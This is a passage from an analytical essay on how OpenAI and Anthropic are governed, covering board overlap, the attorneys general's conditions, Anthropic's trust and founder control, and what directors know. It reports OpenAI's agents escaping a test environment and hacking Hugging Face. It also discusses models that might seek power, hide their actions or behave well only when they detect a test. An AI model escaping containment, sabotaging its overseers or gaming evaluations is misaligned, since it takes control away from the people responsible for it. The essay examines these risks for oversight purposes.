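The rule's effect depends first on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it draws the line. If the directors have to choose between another month of safety tests and a launch date that would please a large customer, that is clearly a safety issue, so they aren't allowed to consider the customer's money. But if they have to decide whether to spend $5 billion on more data centres or on research into controlling AI systems, or whether to lobby against a safety law, they could treat the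 decision as an ordinary business matter and weigh profits as usual, even though it could affect safety more than a month of tests would. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying.

The word "mission" causes a second problem. OpenAI has argued that releasing AI broadly can make it safer by giving society a chance to adapt. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have written that the safer future is one in which power is widely distributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who believes this can vote for an early release on safety grounds alone, so the rule against considering shareholders may not change the vote.

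Not For Private Gain also rates this condition "potentially noncompliant". Its main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

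Those were bad decisions, but as far as anyone outside knows, staff made them, and the rule binds directors. Nobody has shown that a director put money ahead of the mission. That would be very hard to show, because directors rarely write down that they are ignoring safety for revenue. The coalition has suggested that the attorneys general ask for records made at the time of important safety decisions. These would at least show what information the directors had and what reasons they gave.

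### Does the Foundation supervise itself?

All nine voting directors of the company are also directors of the Foundation. Critics had objected to this from the start. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, whose coalition EyesOnOpenAI had campaigned over the restructuring, said "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here" (Route Fifty, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

Suppose the company wants to sell a large part of its business and needs the Foundation's approval. Nine people vote for the sale as directors of the company, then vote on it again as members of the Foundation's 11-person board, alongside Kolter and Christiano. Approval takes six votes, so the nine can approve the sale even if Kolter and Christiano both object. To block it, those two would have to persuade four of the nine to change their minds.

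The second vote matters legally because the nine, as Foundation directors, owe their duties to the mission and the public, and an attorney general can sue them for neglecting those duties. A conscientious director might vote for the sale at the first meeting and against it at the second. Not For Private Gain doubts that even well-informed people acting in good faith could do this consistently. The coalition argued in 2025 that if the directors' main loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them is "effectively meaningless".

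OpenAI responds that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some weight because in November 2023 a nonprofit board that knew too little about its company failed to control it. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders could have the same problem. But Kolter attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives all the information regularly shared with its directors. The Foundation's other directors could do the same, which would keep them informed without giving them duties to shareholders.

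The old structure also had no separate supervisor. One nonprofit board oversaw both the charity and the business, but it owed its duty to the mission. The directors are mostly the same people as before, but serving on the new company's board gives them a second duty, partly to shareholders, that can conflict with the first.

Parent companies often put their own people on a subsidiary's board, usually without objection. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary has no other shareholders to disagree with. But outsiders owned 74% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring took effect.

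One way the attorneys general dealt with the overlap was to require annual training on directors' duties for everyone who serves on both boards, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This seems unlikely to help much, because a director can know their legal duties and still find it hard to reject a plan they supported an hour earlier on the other board.

They also required that by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, the Foundation have a second director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had not named one when Not For Private Gain published its review in September, and the two bankers appointed in July had joined both boards. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano on 9 September and said that the appointment built on the commitments made during the attorneys general's reviews. *OpenAI Report Card*, otherwise very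 critical, accepts that it met the requirement.

The two states worded this condition slightly differently. Delaware requires two Foundation directors who don't serve on the company's board, and OpenAI has clearly met that requirement. California requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, Christiano counts. If it means someone already on the board in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which sounds more like the second reading. The first reading is reasonable too, and Christiano brings more to the Foundation than moving an existing director would have. But appointing a new person meant that nobody had to give up a seat on the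 company's board.

The overlap between the two boards has therefore changed little. In October 2025, one of the Foundation's nine directors was not on the company's board, and now two of 11 are not. Four more would have to leave the company's board before a majority of the Foundation's directors served only the Foundation.

The Foundation also has few staff of its own to supervise the company. By September 2026 it had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of employees dedicated to overseeing the company. During Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation doesn't do safety research, but the description was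 odd coming from its chair, because the Foundation's most important legal power is over the company's safety decisions.

The shortage would be easy to fix. The agreements oblige the company to lend the Foundation staff and give it access to research and AI models, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. But most of the directors who would have to insist on this help also sit on the board of the company that would have to provide it.

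Some critics argued that the attorneys general should make OpenAI hand its charitable assets to a nonprofit completely separate from the company. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, did this in the 1990s when it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent foundation would have had no divided loyalties, but it would have had no control over OpenAI's models unless it also received the special voting shares. That control is the main thing the attorneys general kept.

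### What the attorneys general can still do

The agreement with the California Department of Justice has no end date, and neither side can cancel it without the other's written consent. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by September 2026, though the first was not yet due. The meetings are private, so outsiders can't check whether they take place or whether anyone asks difficult questions.

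The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's special shares, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of the state. California's attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the Foundation's expense. Jennings obtained a right for Delaware to receive advance notice of significant governance changes. No such change had publicly come up by September 2026, so nobody knows how well these requirements work.

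The notice gives the attorneys general time to go to court, but not a veto. They have no say in who becomes a director, and California's notice requirement doesn't cover appointments or the board's findings on independence. If OpenAI's directors appointed three close friends to the board and declared them independent, an attorney general would have to argue afterwards that the directors had broken the agreement or neglected the mission. Disputes over California's agreement go to the state court in San Francisco.

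Both officials said in 2025 that they would keep watching OpenAI and were prepared to sue. Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, his office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", and that the company created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, including more isolated test environments.

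Bonta could have brought claims of that kind against a company with no nonprofit parent and no special agreement. Bringing them shows that he is willing to take OpenAI to court, which makes his other powers more credible, but the claims concern the company's conduct. A case against the Foundation's directors for failing to supervise the company would test the 2025 conditions much more directly, and a court would have to consider whether nine people can really oversee themselves.

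## Can a trust without a financial stake choose better directors?

OpenAI's directors largely supervise themselves, because nine people sit on both the board that runs the company and the board that appoints its directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the directors, and no trustee is a director or owns shares in the company. Whether this gives Anthropic better directors depends on the trustees' choices and on who can overrule them.

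### The trustees and their one share

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design it, describe it as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Trustees serve paid one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company.

Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four on 21 October 2026:

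- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped to show that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October 2026.

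The trust elects and removes directors through a single Class T share, so Anthropic calls them Class T directors. Morley and colleagues described a five-person board on which the trust would choose one director at first and eventually three. Anthropic tied the increases to time and the money it had raised, and promised the trust a majority within four years. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses an AI model to check its facts, the last increase took effect in November 2024. But the trust's appointees didn't become a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the fourth on a board that had grown to seven.

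If the wiki's date is right, the trust took about 17 months to use a power it already had. Anthropic still kept its promise, since the four years would have run until 2027, and a few part-time trustees may need time to find a good director. But the delay was enough to keep the trust from controlling the board during those months, without anyone having to oppose it.

### Who elected whom

A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out from the company's charter who elects each director. This was the board on 7 October 2026, before the stock market listing:

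| Director | Position | Who elects the seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President; chairs the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
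| Vacant | | The trust |

With one of its seats vacant, the trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, so until the trust filled the seat, the Amodeis and Razavi could pass a decision even if all three of the trust's directors opposed it.

### What the co-founders control

Anthropic filed its S-1 registration statement with American regulators on 26 October 2026. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). The offering was for 980 million shares, of which the company itself was selling about 956 million, which would raise roughly $79 billion before fees. Trading on Nasdaq was due to start on 19 November and the sale to close the next day.

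The buyers get very little influence over the company. The seven co-founders hold their 50.1% of the general vote through Founder LLC, which owns a single Class F share. According to Anthropic, the general vote elects every director except the Class T directors. Holders of Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, have the other 49.9%. The founders also own a combined 1.7 billion or so Class A shares, based on holdings Financial Express took from the prospectus, so their total share of the vote is somewhat above 50.1%.

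Each of the seven founders in Founder LLC has one vote, and the majority decides how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that any four of them can direct it. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no vote. Dario Amodei can't control the company's shareholder votes by himself, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. But the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since, and two are siblings, so they may not outvote each other very often.

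Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they would keep only a fifth of any gain from a higher share price. A large charitable pledge can still make someone want the price to rise, as the OpenAI Foundation's holding shows.

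The founders' votes also don't depend on how many shares they own. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus, adds that new share issues won't dilute those votes. A founder who sold most of their stock could apparently keep the same say over who sits on the board.

The 50.1% vote can't elect the Class T directors, but it can probably decide who holds Razavi's seat. Preferred shareholders elected her before the listing, but under the prospectus the general vote elects every director outside Class T. If the board keeps seven seats after the listing, the trust will elect four directors and the founders will decide who gets the other three. Outside investors, who chose one director when Anthropic was private, won't be able to choose any without the founders' agreement.

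Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, not because of the founders' votes. The resulting exemption let Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, so a trust that is independent of management is the reason a manager can help nominate directors. The exemption makes more sense when the controlling holder is a parent company that can protect its own money. Anthropic's trust has no money in the company, and the people whose interests it is supposed to protect have no vote.

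Hastings's role as lead independent director matters more than it would at most companies, because the chair of Anthropic's board is an executive and the chief executive's sister. A lead independent director usually chairs the meetings that outside directors hold without executives. If those directors had doubts about management, Hastings would be the natural person to convene them.

The founders' control can end. Only continuing founders vote in Founder LLC, so if two left, three of the remaining five could direct the 50.1%. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will split into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. Companies have often used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. Staggered terms also make it harder for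 ordinary shareholders to remove bad directors.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its power. If someone not bound by Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a weak backup, since Anthropic created the trust because it thought they weren't enough by themselves.

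### Who can overrule or abolish the trust?

The S-1 makes it fairly clear who elects which directors. It is harder to establish who can take the trust's power away.

Anthropic deliberately limited the trustees' power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post, quotes the trust's designers as saying that a supermajority of stockholders can amend it, as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Some safeguard is reasonable, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise do much if they turned out to be foolish or corrupt. But if the required majority is easy to reach, the trust can use its power only as long as the stockholders don't object.

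The size of that majority was not public when Anthropic announced the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later post by someone who had obtained the charter from the State of Delaware, gave the thresholds for changing the charter's provisions on the trust. According to Longterm Wiki, from November 2025 a change needed either 85% of the voting power or a vote that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Holders of over 15% of the votes could therefore have blocked a change by the first route.

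Those figures come from an old charter, which Anthropic amended in the autumn of 2026, so they may not apply to the listed company. loops found nothing in the amended version that lets other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires supermajorities of several classes of shares and the trust's consent. Delaware's usual rule is similar. It gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

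The trust agreement could undo this protection. loops concluded that any method of dismantling the trust must be in that agreement, which Anthropic has not published. If it obliges the trustees to consent whenever enough stockholders ask, the charter's requirement of consent gives little protection. OpenAI's agreement with California is public, so critics could identify the clauses they thought the company had broken, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that with the trust agreement.

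The S-1 also introduced a new group of voters. Employees other than the co-founders will receive Class E shares, which have no economic rights and which, according to Anthropic, can vote "only on certain limited matters". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither his summary nor the prospectus's cover page, which introduces the Class E shares, gives the majority they would need, and the cover page doesn't list the limited matters. The threshold matters because a popular chief executive could probably win over a bare majority of employees in a week but would find it difficult to get 85%.

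If Mowshowitz is right, public shareholders couldn't abolish the trust by themselves, but the founders and employees could. They would also be the most likely to object if the trust acted against management. And because they tend to own a lot of stock, they might oppose the trust for the same financial reasons as other shareholders.

### What if the trust wanted a new chief executive?

Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei should no longer run Anthropic, and all seven founders disagree. The trustees can't dismiss him, so they would have to persuade the board to do it. Assume the board has the same six members as in October 2026, with one of the trust's seats still vacant.

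Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan might all agree with the trustees, but three votes wouldn't be enough. Under Delaware's default rule, a board with seven seats needs four directors present to hold a meeting, so the Amodeis and Razavi could block a decision by staying away. OpenAI's three independent directors had the same problem in 2023 and needed Ilya Sutskever's vote. Anthropic's independent directors would need Razavi's vote, and as an investor she would probably be reluctant to remove the founder of such a valuable company. After the listing, she would also need the founders' votes to be re-elected.

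The trust could instead fill its vacant seat. Anthropic says the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. Unless an exception applied, it could choose a fourth director who shared its doubts about Amodei, even if the founders disagreed.

One of the trust's existing directors might also refuse to dismiss Amodei. The trustees could then remove that director and elect someone else, and the founders couldn't use their 50.1% to stop them. But every director has to exercise their own judgment, so if the new director had promised in advance to vote for the dismissal, Amodei's lawyers would have an obvious argument against it.

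The board could dismiss Amodei as chief executive at once with four votes. He would remain a director, because the founders' votes decide who holds his seat. His sister would also remain on the board, so his successor would have to work with both of them. The founders couldn't reappoint him by a shareholder vote, because the board chooses the chief executive. But they could vote down any proposal for which the new chief executive needed shareholder approval, such as a merger.

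The founders could also try to overrule the trust. If employees' votes count for this in the way Mowshowitz suggests, the founders would ask the staff to help them take away the trust's power to elect directors, then elect a board that would reinstate Amodei. OpenAI's employees had no vote and had to threaten to resign, but Anthropic's may be able to get the same result without anyone leaving. That would damage the company less but weaken the trustees' authority just as much.

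The founders could still threaten to resign. They have already left one AI developer together and started another, and many of their colleagues might follow them. So if the trustees had filled all their seats, they could probably force a change of chief executive, but the change would last only if they convinced a good part of the staff that it was justified. They would do better to fill the fourth seat before a dispute, because staff might suspect that a director elected during one was there only to dismiss Amodei.

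### Are the trust's directors any better?

The designers argue that directors are more likely to protect the public if the people who can remove them have nothing to gain from a higher share price. Anthropic expected this to matter most at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far outside the company. For example, a Class T director who voted to delay a profitable model would answer to trustees who lost no money from the delay, while an ordinary director would answer to shareholders who did.

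The argument about incentives is good, but there is little evidence yet that the trust chooses differently from anyone else. Shareholders of a large company might well have elected people like Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. If the trust improves the board, it may do so by changing what those directors feel free to do. Outsiders can observe that only if the trust's directors disagree publicly with management.

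Directors chosen by the trust can still have conflicts of interest, even though the trust has no stake in Anthropic's profits. Narasimhan runs Novartis, while Anthropic has reported research partnerships with six organisations that are developing medicines, including Bristol Myers Squibb, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Prices IPO At $83 Per Share* (2026). Bristol Myers Squibb competes with Novartis. Narasimhan may need to stay out of decisions about these partnerships, though they are unlikely to affect his judgment of whether a model is safe to release. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

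Another objection is that the trustees know too little about AI safety to pick directors who understand it. Anthropic listed AI safety first among the fields in which trustees were supposed to have expertise, but none of the current four made a career in it. Paul Christiano, one of the original five trustees, worked in AI safety, but he left the trust in 2024 for a job in the US government and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

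Stubbs comes closest among the current trustees. He uses AI in his research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted results when a model can give different answers to the same question. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology. With that background, he should be good at noticing when a test doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it, and he could ask board candidates useful questions. He would know less about the particular ways safety tests of AI models go wrong.

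Anthropic's reply is that the trust has to deal with more than technical safety. When the trust appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) quoted Daniela Amodei as saying that his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah making a similar case for expertise in geopolitics. It is reasonable for the trust to have both kinds of expertise. But it had a seat to fill in October 2026, and a body of five could cover economics and geopolitics and still have room for one person who has spent years studying how to make AI systems safe.

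The seat was open because Cuéllar, a trustee since January, had left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, so within eight months he went from overseeing the company's leaders to working for one of them. OpenAI had similarly hired Fidji Simo from its board.

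Anthropic wanted Cuéllar for his experience of government, and nothing suggests that he was seeking the job while he was a trustee. A future trustee might, however. Trustees can't own shares, but the prospect of a senior job at Anthropic could be worth far more to them than their fees. A rule that made them wait two years before joining the company would solve most of this problem. Anthropic would occasionally lose a good hire, but that seems a minor drawback compared with keeping the trustees independent of the managers they may one day have to replace.

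## What should directors of a frontier AI developer know?

Together, Anthropic's trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The directors they elect make far more of the company's decisions, and people disagree about what those directors should know.

### What the companies look for

When OpenAI appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo in March 2024, it stressed their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complicated regulation. A board needs members who can plan for the chief executive's successor and notice when the accounts look odd. OpenAI's board also needs someone who knows how to dismiss a chief executive safely, because its dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 nearly destroyed the company.

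Anthropic has put more weight on experience with regulated and dangerous products. Its prospectus cites Vas Narasimhan's leadership of a large company in a highly regulated industry, as Financial Express reported. When he joined, Anthropic compared its own work to his work getting powerful technology to people safely. Narasimhan trained as a doctor and ran drug development at Novartis before becoming its chief executive. Drug companies learn to distrust promising early results, and they define success before a trial starts. But a drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator has reviewed the evidence. An AI developer mostly decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough, so Narasimhan has less experience making that decision than his career suggests.

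Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI director and former head of the National Security Agency, knows how foreign intelligence services work, and those services would like to steal the most capable models. Chris Liddell, a former deputy White House chief of staff, knows how governments make decisions. Neither background helps much in judging whether a model is deceiving the people who test it.

Liddell was also chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper. Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei as saying that his kind of "judgement and experience" was exactly what the company looked for. On this view, a director needs good judgement and can hire experts for the rest.

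Critics who worry about catastrophic risk, such as Mowshowitz, want directors and trustees who understand AI safety themselves. The knowledge of Anthropic's trustees matters for more than choosing directors, because they also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

Suppose staff tell the board that a new model never tried to sabotage its overseers in 300 test runs. A model that attempts sabotage 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. If customers then gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would attempt sabotage about 10,000 times a day. Narasimhan should spot this problem, as should Robin Vince, a former chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs. A good generalist would ask who designed the test and whether their bonus depends on the launch.

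Directors with no background in AI safety are less likely to ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested. If it could, the 300 runs might show only that it behaves well when it detects a test. These directors might also not ask how hard the staff had tried to provoke the bad behaviour. A board can hire an adviser who would ask both questions, but its directors have to realise that they need one, and an adviser has no vote.

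### How the complaint changed after 2023

After November 2023, critics of OpenAI's old board usually complained that it lacked corporate experience. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted with the majority, said much the same. Helen Toner instead blamed Altman for keeping information from the board. If she is right, he could have done the same to a board of veteran executives, though they might have insisted on regular reports sooner.

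OpenAI gave its board the corporate experience it had lacked, but the board lost expertise in AI when Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, and Toner, a specialist in AI policy, left. For more than eight months, until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024, no director had made a career in AI research. OpenAI more or less acknowledged this gap when it described Kolter's appointment as adding expertise in AI safety.

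OpenAI then went back to recruiting executives, including Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Vince. By the time its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the natural complaint was that only one of its directors could examine a safety test in detail, though plenty were qualified to oversee a bank.

### Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In that role he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. The method did a lot to make ChatGPT usable.

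He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its work included studying whether a model could threaten its developers, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, a Spanish-language report that draws on TechCrunch. In 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he worked on testing frontier models, including for capabilities that matter to national security.

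In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He cautioned that these figures express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. They imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expects the annual risk to rise.

He expects AI systems to take over AI research, perhaps soon. Better systems would do more and better research, which would produce still better systems. He thinks algorithms could improve more in the first six months after full automation than in the roughly nine years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it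 had done, and he takes recent incidents as evidence that the danger is no longer only theoretical.

The speed of progress is the least certain part of this argument, as Christiano acknowledges. He calls the evidence on how strongly AI research would accelerate itself very uncertain, and thinks full automation could be several months or several years away. Someone who expected slower progress could accept everything he says about training and still give a much lower estimate for the next three years.

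Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He says his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He also thinks reaching an acceptable level of risk would take national and international coordination, which implies that good oversight at OpenAI would help but wouldn't be enough.

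Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation's notice describes a more limited role. He votes on the Foundation's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but he is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group. The observer seat could still be useful, because he can hear what the company plans to build before a finished model reaches the committee.

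He is also keeping his government job as a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal restricts his government work but leaves him free to vote on OpenAI's releases. This arrangement seems right for OpenAI, but it means CAISI can no longer use one of the people best able to test frontier models, even when the model comes from another company.

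Cadena 3 doubted that the recusals would calm worries about the industry's influence on policy. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies recruit senior officials in order to influence regulation. It said Christiano had led CAISI, though he had been its head of AI safety and worked under a director. The worry is still fair, because the Foundation has not explained whether an industry-wide safety standard counts as a matter related to OpenAI, or how Christiano should treat what he learned at CAISI about rivals' unreleased models. But he would be an odd choice if OpenAI wanted a friendly voice in government, since he had just said publicly that the company wasn't on track to be safe.

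### Who is on the boards now

The table counts each voting director once, under the field they had worked in longest before joining the developer or its board. It covers the OpenAI boards after Christiano's appointment and the six Anthropic directors named in the October 2026 prospectus.

| Main career | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | 2 | 0 | 1 |
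| Business, finance or law | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Medicine and drug development | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| National security | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 6 |

No voting member of OpenAI Group's board made a career in AI research. Anthropic's board has one career AI researcher, Dario Amodei, who is also the chief executive the board is supposed to oversee.

The coding rule is crude. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Reed Hastings all studied computer science and built software companies. Liddell could be counted under government. Daniela Amodei managed safety and policy teams at OpenAI before she co-founded Anthropic. But under any sensible version of the rule, neither company's board has a voting outside director who has done research on AI safety.

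OpenAI can reply that the Foundation's safety committee makes the decisions for which such knowledge matters most, and that both of its directors who are AI researchers sit on that committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no AI researcher, and one of its two members, Narasimhan, also chairs the committee on executive pay and runs Novartis.

Anthropic could change this without asking any current director to leave, because its trustees have a vacant seat that they could give to a safety researcher. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, still listed Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent as a director in May 2026, but Kreps had left the board by October.

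Suitable directors are hard to find because many of the people who understand frontier safety tests work for a developer, used to work for one, or depend on a developer's grants. Pay is another difficulty. Under a policy that Financial Express described, Anthropic's outside directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 a year in stock. That money would matter little to Hastings, but a researcher who earns $150,000 at a nonprofit would make almost three times as much from the board as from their job, mostly in shares that might lose value if they voted to delay a model.

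### What accountants and bankers can teach AI boards

The best-studied expertise rule for directors concerns accounting. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the SEC to make listed companies disclose whether their audit committee had at least one financial expert and, if not, explain why. The SEC first proposed a narrow definition of expert centred on accounting. After companies complained that they would struggle to find enough qualified people, the SEC broadened the definition to include people who had supervised accountants, so many former chief executives qualify.

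In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?* (2005), Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu examined share prices in the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors who joined audit committees. Prices rose on average when the new director was an expert in accounting, but didn't react when the director had only broader financial experience. Share prices reflect what investors expect rather than what directors go on to do, but the result is a reason to be wary of loose definitions of expertise.

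Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha's *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2005) compared 159 American companies that had to correct their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with similar companies that didn't. Companies with an independent director who had financial expertise were less likely to issue a correction, but those with more independent boards or audit committees were not. This doesn't prove that the experts prevented anything, because well-run companies may attract better directors. It does suggest that a board needs a director who is both independent and expert, and neither OpenAI Group nor Anthropic has one among its voting directors.

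A similar rule for AI would be much harder to write. AI safety lacks the exams and agreed standards that let a company check whether an accountant is qualified, and its leading researchers disagree about how large the risk is. If a law merely required "AI expertise", companies would probably soon count anyone who had run a software business as an expert.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, as amended in 2018, requires bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The committee must include at least one person with experience identifying, assessing and managing risk at a large, complex firm. The Federal Reserve's rule also requires an independent director to chair the committee.

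Silicon Valley Bank was subject to these rules when it failed in March 2023, with more than $200 billion in assets. It had no working chief risk officer for much of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that managers hadn't given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks, and that the directors hadn't held the managers to account. A bank can therefore have a qualified person on the committee and still tell the board too little. This one failure doesn't show that the rule is useless, since it may have prevented an unknown number of others.

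Expertise can also lead a company to take more risk. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson studied American bank holding companies before and during the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They measured how many of each bank's independent directors were financial experts, mostly people who had worked in banking or held finance jobs elsewhere. Banks with more of these experts took more risk before the crisis, as measured by both their balance sheets and their share prices. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it.

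Minton and her colleagues concluded that the experts had supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Directors who understood those risks were more comfortable taking them. The researchers also tested the more obvious explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans, and found no evidence for it.

Knowledge helps directors get what they already want, which may be the most worrying result in the literature for AI developers. A director who knows how to train a powerful model and owns shares in the company might make the board more willing to take risks. The case for putting a safety researcher on the board therefore depends partly on what that person cares about, which a list of qualifications won't show.

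Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found more encouraging results for part of the same period in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored more than 70 American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score covered the chief risk officer's seniority and pay, the experience of the directors on the risk committee, and how often the committee met. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns. The two studies are reasonably consistent if experts on a board reduce risk mainly when that is their job and they have powerful staff to help them.

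The SEC has favoured general judgement over specialist expertise, at least for computer security. In March 2022 it proposed that listed companies disclose whether any director had expertise in cybersecurity, but it dropped the idea from its final rule in July 2023. Critics had warned that there weren't enough qualified people and that companies would feel pressed to hire a specialist for show. The SEC decided that directors with broad skills in strategy and risk often oversee technical subjects well without being specialists. The final rule still requires companies to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risks and what expertise the responsible managers have.

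That was probably a reasonable decision for cybersecurity. A board can hire any of hundreds of firms to attack the company's systems and report what they find, and it can compare the results with established standards. Far fewer people could give a board an outside opinion on whether a frontier model might resist human control. This shortage makes it harder to find a qualified director, but it also makes it riskier to rely on hiring an adviser later.

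### What judges expect of directors

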